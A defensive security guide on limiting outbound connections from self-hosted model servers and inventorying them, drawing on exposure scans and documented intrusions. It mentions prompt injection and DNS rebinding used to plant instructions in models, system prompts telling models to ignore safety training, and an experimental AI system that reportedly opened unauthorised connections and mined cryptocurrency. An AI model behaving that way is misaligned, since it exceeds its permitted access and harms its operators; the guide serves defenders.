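# Restricting outbound traffic from self-hosted AI model servers and keeping a complete inventory of them

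## What a model server is and what it connects to

A model server is a program that loads a trained AI model and answers requests over a network. Common open-source examples are vLLM, Ollama and LMDeploy. An organisation self-hosts when it runs such a program on machines that it owns or rents and configures itself. The alternative is to send requests to a model provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, whose staff run the servers. Self-hosting keeps prompts and replies inside the organisation, but makes it responsible for securing the server.

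That work includes two related tasks, restricting egress and keeping an endpoint inventory. Egress means the connections that a server opens to other machines, inside or outside the organisation. A model endpoint is a network address at which a model server answers requests, and the inventory is the maintained record of every endpoint, with its owner, software version, exposure and permitted egress.

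### One request, from caller to reply

Suppose an employee asks an internal chatbot to describe a photograph. The chatbot's software, which is the caller, opens a connection to a gateway and sends the question and the photograph's web address. The gateway is a service in front of the model servers that authenticates callers and routes their requests. It opens a separate connection to the model endpoint and uses one route there, which is a path such as /v1/chat/completions that may have its own access rules.

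The gateway matters because the server's own API key check can leave some routes unprotected. According to vLLM's *Security* page, the API key that an operator can set protects only routes that begin with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. The /invocations route gives access to the same model without a key. vLLM's developers therefore advise operators to put the server behind a proxy that forwards requests only to selected routes.

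vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes the processes that handle a request inside the server. An API server process receives the request, splits the text into tokens (the numbered word fragments that a model works on) and loads any media. To load the photograph, it has to open its own connection to whatever host the caller named. It then passes the request to the engine core, a process that selects which requests run at each step. The engine core sends the computation to GPU workers, one for each graphics processor, and every worker holds the model weights or a share of them. The results return to the API server, which streams the reply to the gateway as the model produces it. A single machine with four GPUs typically runs six processes for one server: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

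A model too large for one machine needs workers on several, which send internal traffic over the network. vLLM handles this traffic with PyTorch Distributed, a library that sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. It can open a port on every network interface even when vLLM runs on a single host, so a model server may be listening on interfaces its operator didn't choose. Other servers have similar components. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a bug in the part of llama.cpp, another open-source model server, that spreads work across machines. Anyone who could reach that part could crash it or run code on it without logging in.

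From the model server's side, the connections look like this:

| Connection | Who opens it | Direction for the model server |
|---|---|---|
| Caller to gateway | Caller | None; it ends at the gateway |
| Gateway to API server process | Gateway | Inbound |
| API server process, engine core and workers on one machine | The server's own processes | Stays inside the machine |
| Between machines that share one model | Either machine | Inbound and outbound, on the internal network |
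| Fetching media that the caller named | API server process | Outbound |
| Downloading model weights | Model server, usually when it starts | Outbound |
| Reply to the gateway | Nobody; it travels on the gateway's connection | No new connection |

### Why a reply can leave when new connections cannot

A connection is outbound if the server opens it, regardless of which way most of the data flows. A long reply to a client's request is therefore part of an inbound connection, even though the data leaves the server.

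A stateful firewall enforces this distinction with a table that has one row for every open connection. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, published in 2009 by NIST, the US standards agency, describes a typical row as holding the two addresses, the port numbers and the connection's state. For example, when the gateway at 10.0.1.5 connects from its port 40112 to port 8000 on the model server at 10.0.2.20, the firewall checks that its inbound rules allow the connection and adds a row. The server's replies to port 40112 on the gateway match that row, so the firewall lets them pass. If a program on the model server then tries to reach 203.0.113.9 on port 443, no row matches, and the firewall drops the packet unless an outbound rule permits that destination. Marking the packet as part of an established connection does not help the program, because the firewall still looks for a matching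 row in its table.

Cloud firewalls work the same way. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its per-machine firewalls security groups. AWS's *Amazon EC2 security group connection tracking* page warns that changing a rule does not immediately interrupt connections already in the table, which last until they time out. The default timeout for an idle TCP connection is five days on most machine types but 350 seconds on most of the newest. An operator who discovers an intruder and tightens the outbound rules may therefore leave the intruder's existing connection running. To cut it immediately, AWS suggests network access control lists, which are stateless, meaning they keep no table and check every packet in both directions, so replies need their own rule.

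Default deny is a rule that blocks every connection not expressly permitted, and the allowlist is the list of permitted destinations. NIST recommended default deny for both inbound and outbound traffic, but most products allow outbound traffic until someone restricts it. According to AWS's *Security group rules*, a new security group starts with a removable rule that permits all outbound traffic. Netgate, which makes the pfSense firewall, writes in its filtering documentation that pfSense and nearly all similar products come with a rule that lets everything on the local network reach the internet.

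In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server fetch an address of the attacker's choosing, often one the attacker cannot reach directly. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* page uses an image-fetching service as its example, and fetching the chatbot's photograph works the same way. If the operator has not restricted which domains the server can fetch from, a caller can replace the photograph's address with that of an internal system. The request then comes from a machine that the internal system may trust.

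Attackers often target the metadata service, an address inside a cloud machine, usually 169.254.169.254, that can return the machine's cloud credentials. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* shows that the response on AWS contains an access key, a secret key and a session token. These credentials are temporary, but until they expire they grant whatever permissions the organisation gave that machine, and they can also work from outside it.

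### Two meanings of "shadow deployment"

Machine-learning engineers use the phrase for a kind of test. In AWS's definition, a team releases version B of a model alongside version A and sends B copies of A's incoming requests without affecting production, so users see only A's answers.

The security meaning comes from "shadow IT", which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines in *Shadow IT* as the unknown assets that people use within an organisation for business purposes. Its examples include servers that an employee brings in without approval and cloud accounts that developers use for testing. A shadow deployment in this sense is a model server that the people responsible for security don't know is running. Most of what is now called "shadow AI" is different. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* covers an NCSC warning from September 2026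 that is mainly about staff who use unapproved AI tools. An employee who pastes a contract into a consumer chatbot creates a real problem but isn't running a model server that the organisation needs to find.

A shadow deployment in the engineers' sense can unintentionally become one in the security sense. Envoy Gateway, an open-source gateway, has a mirroring filter that sends a copy of each request to a second server and, according to its *HTTPRoute Request Mirroring* page, always ignores that server's responses. Suppose a team uses the filter to compare two models for two weeks, picks one and leaves the test server running. Callers never relied on that server's answers, so they won't notice when its software is a year out of date. If the filter also stays on, the forgotten server keeps receiving a live copy of every prompt. AWS's *Shadow tests* describes a managed service that lets a team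 set a test's duration and clean up when it ends, but a team that builds its own mirror has to add an end date itself. This risk is an inference from how mirroring works, not a documented incident, but it is easy to check that every mirroring rule on a gateway points to a server in the inventory.

### What there is to take, and four ways in

Prompts are the most obvious target for an attacker, since staff put contracts, source code and customer records into them. Private model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are another target because anyone who copies them can run the model.

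A credential that an administrator meant for one machine can end up on every machine that runs a model server's workers. When vLLM uses Ray, a framework for distributing work over many machines, it copies the main process's environment variables to the workers, apart from a small set of exceptions and any names that the operator has excluded. vLLM's developers give Hugging Face tokens (which unlock restricted model downloads) and cloud storage keys as examples of what it copies.

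Thieves can also use a server's computing time to mine cryptocurrency or run models at someone else's expense. Microsoft researchers found that attackers had broken into LiteLLM gateways, taken API keys and installed a mining program, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure*. Many other servers can be accessed without a break-in. More than half of the 7,675 open Ollama servers in a November 2026 scan by the security company Rapid7 showed signs of outside access, as Cornelißen reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

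An outside caller can cause a model server to make unwanted outbound connections, either by getting it to fetch an address or by exploiting a flaw to run code on it, as in the LiteLLM case.

They can also start with a malicious model file or software package. Some model formats can carry code that runs when a program loads the file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious models by their behaviour, lists the sequences of system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) that reveal such files. To steal credentials, the code opens a sensitive file, reads it, connects to a remote machine and sends the contents. To mine cryptocurrency, it starts a mining program and connects to a mining pool. To open a reverse shell, it connects to the attacker's machine, redirects its own input and output to that connection and starts a command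 shell. The attacker then types commands over a connection that began inside the network, so inbound rules don't block it. Default deny on egress stops all three when the code tries to connect. But the paper also lists code that alters the machine's own firewall, which is a good reason to enforce the block outside the model server.

An attacker with a stolen administrator account doesn't need a malicious file or a software flaw to get in. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate break-ins, includes a constructed scenario in which an attacker guesses a weak root password, installs a mining program, adds three mechanisms to keep it running and clears the login record. On a Ray cluster, an attacker doesn't even need root access, because anyone who can connect to the cluster can run code on every machine in it. An allowlist gives the least protection against a stolen account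 that can also edit it.

The last way is code that the model writes. vLLM has an optional demonstration tool, off by default, that runs a model's Python code in a container on the same host. vLLM's developers warn that the container has no network isolation by default, so the code may reach internal services and the metadata service. An attacker can influence that code by planting instructions in text the model reads, which is called prompt injection. An attacker may not be necessary. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Spotlight artificial intelligence in the workplace* describes a March 2026 incident at Alibaba in which an experimental AI system created unauthorised network connections and began mining cryptocurrency with no outside involvement.

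Egress rules can act on all four because each ends in an attempt to connect out. They don't stop a stranger from using an open model, because the prompt arrives on an inbound connection and the firewall's state table lets the reply out, as it would for a colleague. Only access control on the endpoint stops that, and someone has to know the endpoint exists to add it.

### Why egress rules and the inventory depend on each other

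An egress rule has to attach to something, such as a machine, a subnet or a label. In Kubernetes, the most common system for running containers across many machines, the rules apply to pods, which are small groups of containers. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* page states that a pod may open any outbound connection unless some egress policy selects it. As of version 1.36, this part of Kubernetes has no default policy for the whole cluster and cannot log blocked connections. Allowlists for twelve recorded model servers therefore do not restrict a thirteenth that a developer started in a namespace (a named section of the cluster) without a policy. No one will notice the gap either, because, as the NCSC argues more generally in *Asset management*, missing security controls go unseen on assets that nobody is tracking.

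Broad rules weaken this dependence. One policy can deny egress to every pod in a namespace, recorded or not, and a firewall can do the same for a subnet. Such rules are the better starting point, but they miss the workstation under a desk and the cloud account that a developer opened for a test. Someone also still has to write the allowlist, and nobody can judge which destinations a server needs, or when to remove them, without knowing what the server is for and who is responsible for it. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021), guidance on server-side request forgery from a web security non-profit, accordingly recommends that firewall rules have owners and a lifecycle.

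Firewall logs also help keep the inventory complete. OWASP also recommends recording every accepted and blocked flow at the firewall. A new model server usually begins by downloading weights, which are large. vLLM's developers put a model with 405 billion parameters at roughly 810 gigabytes. If the log shows a transfer of that kind to an address missing from the inventory, the address probably belongs to an unrecorded server. If default deny blocks the download, the developer will often ask why, which reveals the server even sooner. Neither happens when someone copies the weights from an internal file share. Such a server may never attempt an outside connection, so finding it requires searching the organisation's own machines and networks.

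## How model servers go unrecorded, and what happens to them

Security teams often learn of a new system from a purchase order, a cloud bill or a change request. A developer can start a model server without any of these, because Ollama is free and installs with one command, many models are free to download, and the developer's existing workstation is often powerful enough to run one. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) describes the typical users as developers, researchers and hobbyists who follow the quickstart guide and move on once the model works.

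### From a private trial to an open server

A freshly installed Ollama listens on 127.0.0.1, the address a machine uses to reach itself, so only programs on the same machine can use it. Someone who wants to use the model from a second machine has to change the address Ollama listens on (the bind address). The quick way is to set OLLAMA_HOST to 0.0.0.0, which makes Ollama listen on every IPv4 address the machine has. Ollama's local API requires no login, as Cornelißen points out, so anyone who can reach the port can then list, run, copy and create models, and download new ones.

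Docker, a popular program for running software in containers, can open the port even if nobody changes that setting. Ollama's own Docker example publishes the port with the option `-p 11434:11434`, which by default makes it reachable from other machines. A block in ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, does not stop this traffic, because Docker routes it around ufw's rules. Writing `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` instead keeps the port local, although in Docker versions before 28.0.0, machines on the same network segment could still reach it.

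LeakIX blames Ollama's maintainers for this and argues that ordinary users will never set up a proxy with authentication. The maintainers can partly defend themselves because the server is local by default and opening it takes a deliberate step, though the Docker example weakens that defence. Whoever is to blame, an organisation with more than a few developers should assume that one of them has opened a server.

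Servers set up for a trial also stay online after the trial ends. Cornelißen advises readers who check for open servers to remember rented ones set up "just for testing". Some servers in Rapid7's scan of 10 November 2026 still listed models that strangers had put there in June, so for five months either nobody had looked at the list or nobody had acted on it.

A team with its own cloud account can rent a machine with a GPU and run a model server there, and the security team may never see the account. Censys, which scans the whole internet, found in *Ollama Drama* that many open Ollama servers were hosted by cloud and hosting providers. This is consistent with teams renting their own machines but doesn't prove it, because an address at a cloud provider identifies the provider, not the customer. Censys also found servers that software companies appeared to have started for their customers.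 Such a customer may be using a model server that neither party has recorded as the customer's.

Some model servers are installed as part of another product, and the employee who installs it may not think of it as running a model server. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, for example, can use a local model that Ollama serves. According to The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), one of NemoClaw's Windows set-ups exposes Ollama's API without a login. A malicious web page could reach that API by DNS rebinding. The page loads from the attacker's domain, and the attacker then changes the domain's record to point to an address on the victim's side. Because the domain is still the same, the browser sends the page's requests to the local server. The page could then plant lasting instructions in the model.

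Intruders also set up model servers and GPU machines, which an organization would not find by asking staff what they run. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects UNC6508, an espionage group with links to China, of running an open-weight model inside cloud environments it had already breached. According to SiliconANGLE, this benefits the attackers because their prompts never pass through a commercial provider that might monitor them. In April another attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to start GPU machines at a victim's expense.

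How much each of these routes contributes is unknown. An internet scan can show that a server is open, but not why somebody opened it or whether the owner's security team knows about it.

### The SentinelLABS and Censys scan

In the largest published scan, Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, spent 293 days scanning for Ollama servers reachable from the internet. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

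About 36% of those hosts (roughly 63,000) appeared exactly once and produced under 1% of the observations. Another 13% (about 23,000) appeared more than 100 times each, averaging some 240 observations, and produced nearly 76% of the total. SentinelLABS concludes that most of the risk lies in this second group, which is reasonable if attackers want dependable machines. The rarely seen hosts are also a problem for anyone keeping an inventory, because a quarterly search will miss a server that is up for only an afternoon.

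Consumer and business access networks had 56% of the hosts, more than any other network type. When the researchers grouped the same data into broader tiers, the biggest cloud providers and the telecom and residential tier each had 32%. Between 16% and 19% of hosts had no classification, depending on the method, and SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. That probably understates how many hosts have operators outsiders can't identify, because the classification covers only the type of network, and an outsider usually can't tell who rents a cloud machine even when the provider is obvious.

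Over 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model request actions such as running code or querying another system. SentinelLABS rates the combination of tool calling, open access and missing authentication as the most severe risk it found. The 48% figure comes from capability data that each server returned on request, which shows only that a model on the server can produce tool requests. In Ollama's design, the program that called the model carries out those requests. A stranger who calls an open Ollama server directly would therefore normally have to bring their own tools, and would not gain access to the owner's files that way. The danger SentinelLABS describes is real where the owner has also exposed an application that connects the model to internal documents or systems, but the 48% figure does not count those applications.

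The researchers also identified about 5,000 hosts that were capable and dependable, with 87% average uptime. They found 201 hosts running standard system prompts that tell the model to ignore its safety training, and they treat that count as a minimum because they could see only prompts that the API returned.

### What strangers had left on the servers Rapid7 found

SentinelLABS counted opportunities for misuse. Rapid7 looked for signs that strangers had already been there, by reading the list of models on each open server. When a stranger downloads or creates a model, its name appears in that list. Such traces appeared on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%), and Cornelißen's account breaks them down:

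| Trace in the model list | Servers | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Marker names such as "zzvitals-beacon", some containing the server's own IP address | 3,091 | A stranger could change the model list |
| Models loaded from a bare IP address and port | 1,817 | The server probably connected to a stranger's machine |
| Models from free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 | The same |
| "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus" together | 1,190 | Probably small models under false names |
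| Encoded file paths, for example to the Linux password file | 55 | An attempt to read files, with unknown success |

The rows add up to more than 4,209 because one server can carry several traces.

The 1,817 servers, 24% of the total, matter most for egress. When a server loads a model from a stranger's address, the stranger learns that the server accepts commands and can connect to arbitrary machines. An allowlist containing only the model registries the owner uses would have stopped the download. Some of the 1,817 may never have connected out, because callers can also create or copy models under names they choose, which makes a name in a list weaker evidence than a recorded connection. Even so, this is the broadest published measurement of model servers with apparently unrestricted egress.

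The evidence from the 55 servers with file paths needs more cautious interpretation. The paths pointed to password files, environment variables, AWS settings and, on ten servers, Ollama's private key. The method resembles an attack on a flaw that Ollama's developers fixed in version 0.1.34. But Rapid7 only read the lists and did not determine which versions were running or whether any attempt worked. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* also stresses this. Many open servers may have other vulnerabilities, such as the memory leak CVE-2026-7482 in versions before 0.17.1.

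Two more findings are about possible harm. On 79% of the servers, the list included at least one model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud. If the owner had signed the server in to an Ollama account, a stranger could use that account without exploiting any flaw. Rapid7 sent no requests to the models, so it could not tell how many servers were signed in. It also found that 28% of the servers had embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching. Rapid7 suspects that many of these servers support systems that search internal documents, but a server can have an embedding model installed without any documents attached.

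### Why the published totals disagree

Rapid7's total is far below SentinelLABS's, and other counts fall between the two or below both. Censys found about 10,600 instances in research for *Ollama Drama*, and LeakIX found about 12,000. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* compares a researcher's count from April 2026 with a much lower one by Talos, Cisco's security research group. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a broader count of AI endpoints by Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software.

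| Who counted | When | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | Ollama instances | 1,139 |
| Rapid7 | 10 November 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |
| Censys | Undated | "High-confidence" Ollama instances | About 10,600 |
| LeakIX | Published February 2026 | Ollama instances | About 12,000 |
| An independent researcher | April 2026 | Publicly accessible Ollama instances | About 25,000 |
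| Mysterium VPN | Published September 2026 | AI endpoints | 36,769 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | Every Ollama host seen at least once | 175,108 |

The time window explains most of the gap. SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared at any point in 293 days, while Rapid7 counted those that answered on one date. The 7.23 million observations behind the SentinelLABS total of 175,108 hosts average about 24,700 a day. Since each host seen on a given day adds at least one observation, the scan saw at most about 24,700 hosts on an average day, which is close to the single counts from other researchers.

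Changing IP addresses further inflate counts taken over a long period. Internet scanners generally identify a host by its IP address, and many home and office connections get a new one from time to time, so a single workstation could be counted several times. Some of the 63,000 hosts that SentinelLABS saw only once may be machines whose addresses changed, and others may be cloud machines that ran for a day.

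Researchers also mean different things by "open". A server may accept a connection, identify itself as Ollama, return its model list or generate text for a stranger, and fewer servers pass each successive test. Mysterium VPN's count of 36,769 exposed endpoints includes those that required a login at the HTTP level, where a stranger may get no further, though these were only 2% of the total. The count also depends on which ports a scanner checks. Censys checks all 65,535 TCP ports and found over a quarter of its Ollama instances on ports other than the default, 11434, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them.

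Finally, some of the servers are decoys, or honeypots, which security companies run to imitate vulnerable servers and record who attacks them. Rapid7 warned that exposure figures should leave out likely decoys. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes one such network, which belongs to the fraud-detection company Vectoral. Its 14 decoys are too few to distort a total, but nobody has published a count of all the decoys that scanners find.

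These differences between scans make it unsafe to read the counts as a trend. *25,000 Ollama Servers* compares its April figure with the Talos figure from seven months earlier and describes the difference as a 22-fold increase. By the same reasoning, the count would have fallen by about 70% over the next seven months, from 25,000 in April to Rapid7's 7,675 in November. The country rankings also differ, with Germany third in the April count and first in Rapid7's.

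Repeated counts by one organisation are a better guide. Censys found that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI*). In the same research, exposure of industrial control systems rose by 4% (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). The AI category may be wider than model servers, and Censys sells the kind of scanning that such a finding would encourage companies to buy. But a general change in how thoroughly Censys scans would not easily explain the gap between the two figures.

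None of these counts covers servers inside a company network. Internet scanners send packets to public addresses, so they miss any server that has only a private address or is behind a firewall that drops unexpected packets. Such a server may still have no password and unrestricted egress. An intruder who controls one laptop on the network could reach it, and so could a malicious web page of the kind described for NemoClaw. An organisation that finds none of its addresses in an internet scan has learned something about its outer firewall, but very little about how many model servers it has.

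### Theft of computing time

An open server quickly receives unsolicited requests. Vectoral's 14 decoys imitated misconfigured LiteLLM, Ollama and vLLM servers from late October 2026. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, about 1,100 per decoy per day.

About three quarters of the requests were for information such as model lists and version numbers, and only about 6% of the addresses, close to 700, ever asked a model to generate anything. The pattern was similar in an earlier decoy project by the security company GreyNoise, which recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Analysts judged most of that activity to be reconnaissance, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). One of the two main campaigns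 used server-side request forgery.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, documented an attacker who found an Ollama server listening on a public address without authentication, checked that it responded, and set up an attack tool to use it. Sysdig named the tool VAPT after strings in its code. The attacker exploited no software flaw, so no patch would have helped. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes Symantec's report of a more automated attack, in which an AI agent takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Both cases show that criminals use other people's model servers to support attacks, but they don't show how common this is, because each concerns a particular tool.

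Security companies call this theft LLMjacking, a term for two crimes with very different costs. In one, a thief steals the credentials for a paid service and the victim receives the bill. In the other, a thief uses an open self-hosted server, and the victim pays for electricity and perhaps gets slower answers. Sysdig notes that self-hosted capacity has no quota and produces no invoice. This makes it attractive to thieves, and it also means the victim doesn't get the invoice that alerts most victims of credential theft.

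The large sums in the news come from the first crime. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November together with Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, puts victims' losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports from the same research that charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases. Muncaster (2026) gives the highest figure, up to $1 million, in the headline of *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. These figures are compatible if the first is the usual range for serious cases, the second a daily amount and the third the worst case.

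Mandiant's figures come from incident-response work across several cloud and model providers, so they are based on real bills. But companies call in Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong, so its clients are a poor sample of all victims. An organisation shouldn't use $1 million in a risk assessment as the expected cost of an open Ollama server. The figure becomes relevant when a self-hosted server or gateway stores credentials for a paid service, because a thief who gets into it can then use those credentials to run up charges on that service.

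### The attacks on LiteLLM and similar systems

LiteLLM gateways often store those credentials, because many organisations place them between their applications and several model providers. A gateway may hold the providers' API keys, its own master key, the virtual keys it issues to teams, and the address and password of its database. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, a post by Microsoft (2026), details the LiteLLM attack mentioned earlier and break-ins involving RAGFlow, which lets models search documents, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows.

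Microsoft assesses with high confidence that the attackers got in through the exposed LiteLLM gateway. They likely combined CVE-2026-42271, which lets a logged-in user run commands through a test function, with CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in the web framework beneath LiteLLM that can remove the need to log in. Their commands then ran as the gateway's process, with access to whatever the gateway could read.

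The attackers first took keys and passwords from that process's environment variables and sent them to a server they controlled. Next they downloaded a program disguised as an ordinary Linux service, looked for rival mining software, removed the rivals' scheduled tasks, and prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency. They used the stolen database password to copy two LiteLLM tables, one of model settings and one of virtual keys, and sent the contents out in small encoded pieces. They also added their own SSH key to a service account so that they could return after someone fixed the original flaws.

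Almost every stage needed an outbound connection:

| System | Where it connected | What for |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A bare IP address, on port 81 | Regular signals to the attackers |
| LiteLLM | A domain name with an IP address written into it | Avoiding checks on a domain's reputation |
| LiteLLM | Public callback services, which log whatever contacts them | Confirming that code had run; sending out credentials |
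| LiteLLM | The gateway's own PostgreSQL database | Copying model settings and keys |
| RAGFlow | A callback service | Testing whether the server would fetch an address |
| RAGFlow | A bare IP address, on port 19888 | Sending out newly entered provider keys |
| Kestra | A rented server, on port 32991 | A reverse shell |
| Kestra | A public software release site | Downloading the mining program |
| Kestra | A mining pool, on port 443 | Mining |

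An allowlist of the destinations each system needed would have blocked most of these connections. The clear exception is the connection to the database, which LiteLLM can't work without. The attackers could still have read the keys, but they would have had more trouble getting them out. Blocking unusual ports would not have been enough, because the mining pool used port 443, as ordinary encrypted web traffic does.

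The attackers' LiteLLM code tried to send data with Python, then curl, then wget, which Microsoft notes gave them a fallback if egress controls affected one method. A rule based on the destination applies equally to all three, so it doesn't need to cover each program separately. The callbacks are harder to stop because some carried information in the domain name itself, and looking up the name can deliver that information even if the firewall blocks the connection that would follow.

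Egress logs could also have given a warning. In the RAGFlow case, the server fetched an attacker's address several days before the attackers ran code on it. Anyone who noticed a document-search system contacting a public callback service would have had those days to investigate. Once inside, the attackers altered RAGFlow to capture each provider key as staff entered it. An organisation that replaced its keys without cleaning the server would have given the attackers the new ones.

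An egress rule would not have stopped one part of the Kestra break-in. After collecting data from the machine, the attackers saved it in Kestra's own key-value store. They could presumably have fetched it through the same exposed interface they had used to get in, in which case the data would have left as a reply to an inbound request. Microsoft does not report seeing them retrieve it.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that Wiz observed attackers trying to read LiteLLM's master key from the running Python process. Microsoft's advice to keep provider keys in a managed secret store and out of environment variables is sound, but the gateway still has to hold a key in memory while it uses it. Darktrace found a cryptomining attack in June 2026 on a misconfigured AWS machine running LiteLLM. Rankiteo's *LiteLLM* says the attackers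 got in by guessing SSH logins, after which the machine looked up mining domains and kept connections open to them. Blocking those outbound connections would have stopped the mining, whereas patching LiteLLM would have made no difference.

These few cases come from companies that sell products to detect such attacks. The evidence for what happened in each is good, since it includes commands, files and network addresses that other defenders can check, but it doesn't show how common such attacks are. Microsoft also doesn't report whether the owners had inventoried the systems, so the cases support restricting outbound traffic more directly than they support keeping an inventory.

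### A forgotten interface at Optus

A breach unrelated to AI provides better evidence of the harm an untracked interface can cause. In September 2022 an attacker took the personal information of about 9.5 million current and former customers of Optus, an Australian telecoms company. The Australian Communications and Media Authority, the industry regulator, sued Optus and made unusually specific allegations about the breach in a statement filed with the Federal Court in 2024.

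In September 2018 a coding error disabled the access controls on an Optus API, a web interface through which other programs could get customer data. The API was available under two domain names, the company's main website and a second domain that became reachable from the internet in June 2020. In August 2021 Optus noticed the error and fixed it on the main website but not on the second domain. The regulator alleges that Optus had no need to keep the second domain and left it dormant and vulnerable for two years. An attacker found it and collected the data over several days, using what the regulator describes as simple trial and error.

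Optus knew how to repair the fault, since it had done so once, but it had no record linking the fault to every address it affected. A forgotten test copy of a model server can be left unrepaired in the same way. Egress rules would not have helped Optus, because the customer data left in replies to the attacker's own requests. Optus needed to know that the second domain existed and switch it off.

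## Finding every model server

No single source lists every model server. A cloud provider's listing leaves out an office workstation, and a port scan can't detect a program that accepts connections only from its own machine. A thorough search combines seven sources. Cloud listings, Kubernetes records, host data and port scans come first because they can point directly to a running machine or program. Network logs, spending records and staff mostly provide leads that someone has to trace to a machine.

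### Seven places to look

Cloud providers keep a list of what each customer has running. AWS customers can search theirs with Resource Explorer, which AWS has enabled by default since 6 October 2025. The default search covers one Region (a group of data centres in one area), and an administrator has to turn on searches across Regions and accounts. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Resource Explorer*, results are complete only in Regions where the customer has its own index. In other Regions, they include all tagged items but only those untagged items created after the feature was introduced. An untagged GPU machine that someone started years ago and forgot may therefore be missing from the results.

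The tool also covers only certain resource types, although AWS (2025) added 120 types in one release, including some from its managed AI services, SageMaker and Bedrock. A listing shows that a machine exists and whether it has a GPU, but not which program it runs. It leaves out accounts that the organisation doesn't know about.

In Kubernetes, an administrator can list every pod in a cluster with its container image and the number of GPUs it requests. Image names such as `ollama/ollama` identify many model servers, but a team may rebuild an image under an internal name, so the search should also cover start-up commands and GPU requests. It should include deployments with no running pods, because some model servers start only when a request arrives. The search won't find containers that developers start with plain Docker, or model servers in clusters that the central team doesn't administer.

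Host data comes from the monitoring software that many organisations install on their computers. One rule that uses it, Elastic's *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, checks every five minutes for a process named `ollama` that has accepted a connection on port 11434 from outside the usual private address ranges. The rule would miss a server that only colleagues use, a renamed program or a changed port. An inventory needs a broader search for any process named `ollama`, regardless of which port it uses or who connects to it.

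Model files on disk can help identify servers whose programs have been renamed. On Linux, for example, Ollama stores models in `/usr/share/ollama/.ollama/models` by default. GPU use is a weaker sign because training models and rendering video also use GPUs. Checking GPU use also misses some servers because, according to Ollama's *FAQ*, a model can run entirely on the CPU, and Ollama by default unloads a model after five minutes without use. Host data covers only machines with the monitoring software, which lab equipment and personal laptops often lack.

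A port scan can find servers on those unmonitored machines. The scan should run from inside each network segment, since firewalls between segments block much of what a scanner sends from elsewhere. Scanning every address is impractical on IPv6, because a standard subnet has 2^64 addresses and would take about 585,000 years to scan at a million probes per second. The search team should instead collect the IPv6 addresses that routers and monitored hosts have recorded, and scan those.

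DNS logs record the names that machines look up, and flow logs record which addresses exchanged data and how much. Together they can reveal a model download. When Ollama downloads a model over HTTPS, the flow log shows many gigabytes arriving from port 443, and the DNS log may show that the same machine had just looked up Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. But the machine may belong to a researcher who trains models and doesn't serve any. If downloads go through a proxy, the flow log shows the proxy's address, so the team needs the proxy's log. Downloads older than the oldest log entry are missing, as are models copied from an internal file share.

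An organisation's list of machine names is a poor substitute for these logs. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, found that more than 210,000 of about 320,000 exposed AI services had no valid domain name. Names can be just as unhelpful on internal networks. *A Survey on Enterprise Network Security* (2023) describes a large university network where names identified the function of fewer than 10% of active hosts, and the network's managers mostly didn't know what the other hosts did.

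Someone has to pay for a rented GPU machine, so spending records can reveal one even in an account the security team has never seen. Card statements and expense claims matter as much as the main cloud invoice. Spending records won't reveal a model server that runs free software on a computer the organisation already owned.

Staff know about some servers that don't appear in any of these records. A developer may not think of a desktop AI application as a model server, so "Which programs on your machines load a model?" is a better question than "Do you run a model server?" The search team should ask staff before showing them its findings, then share the list and ask who owns each unexplained machine. People forget old tests and leave the organisation, so if a team reports no servers, that is only weak evidence that it has none.

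### From an open port to a confirmed model server

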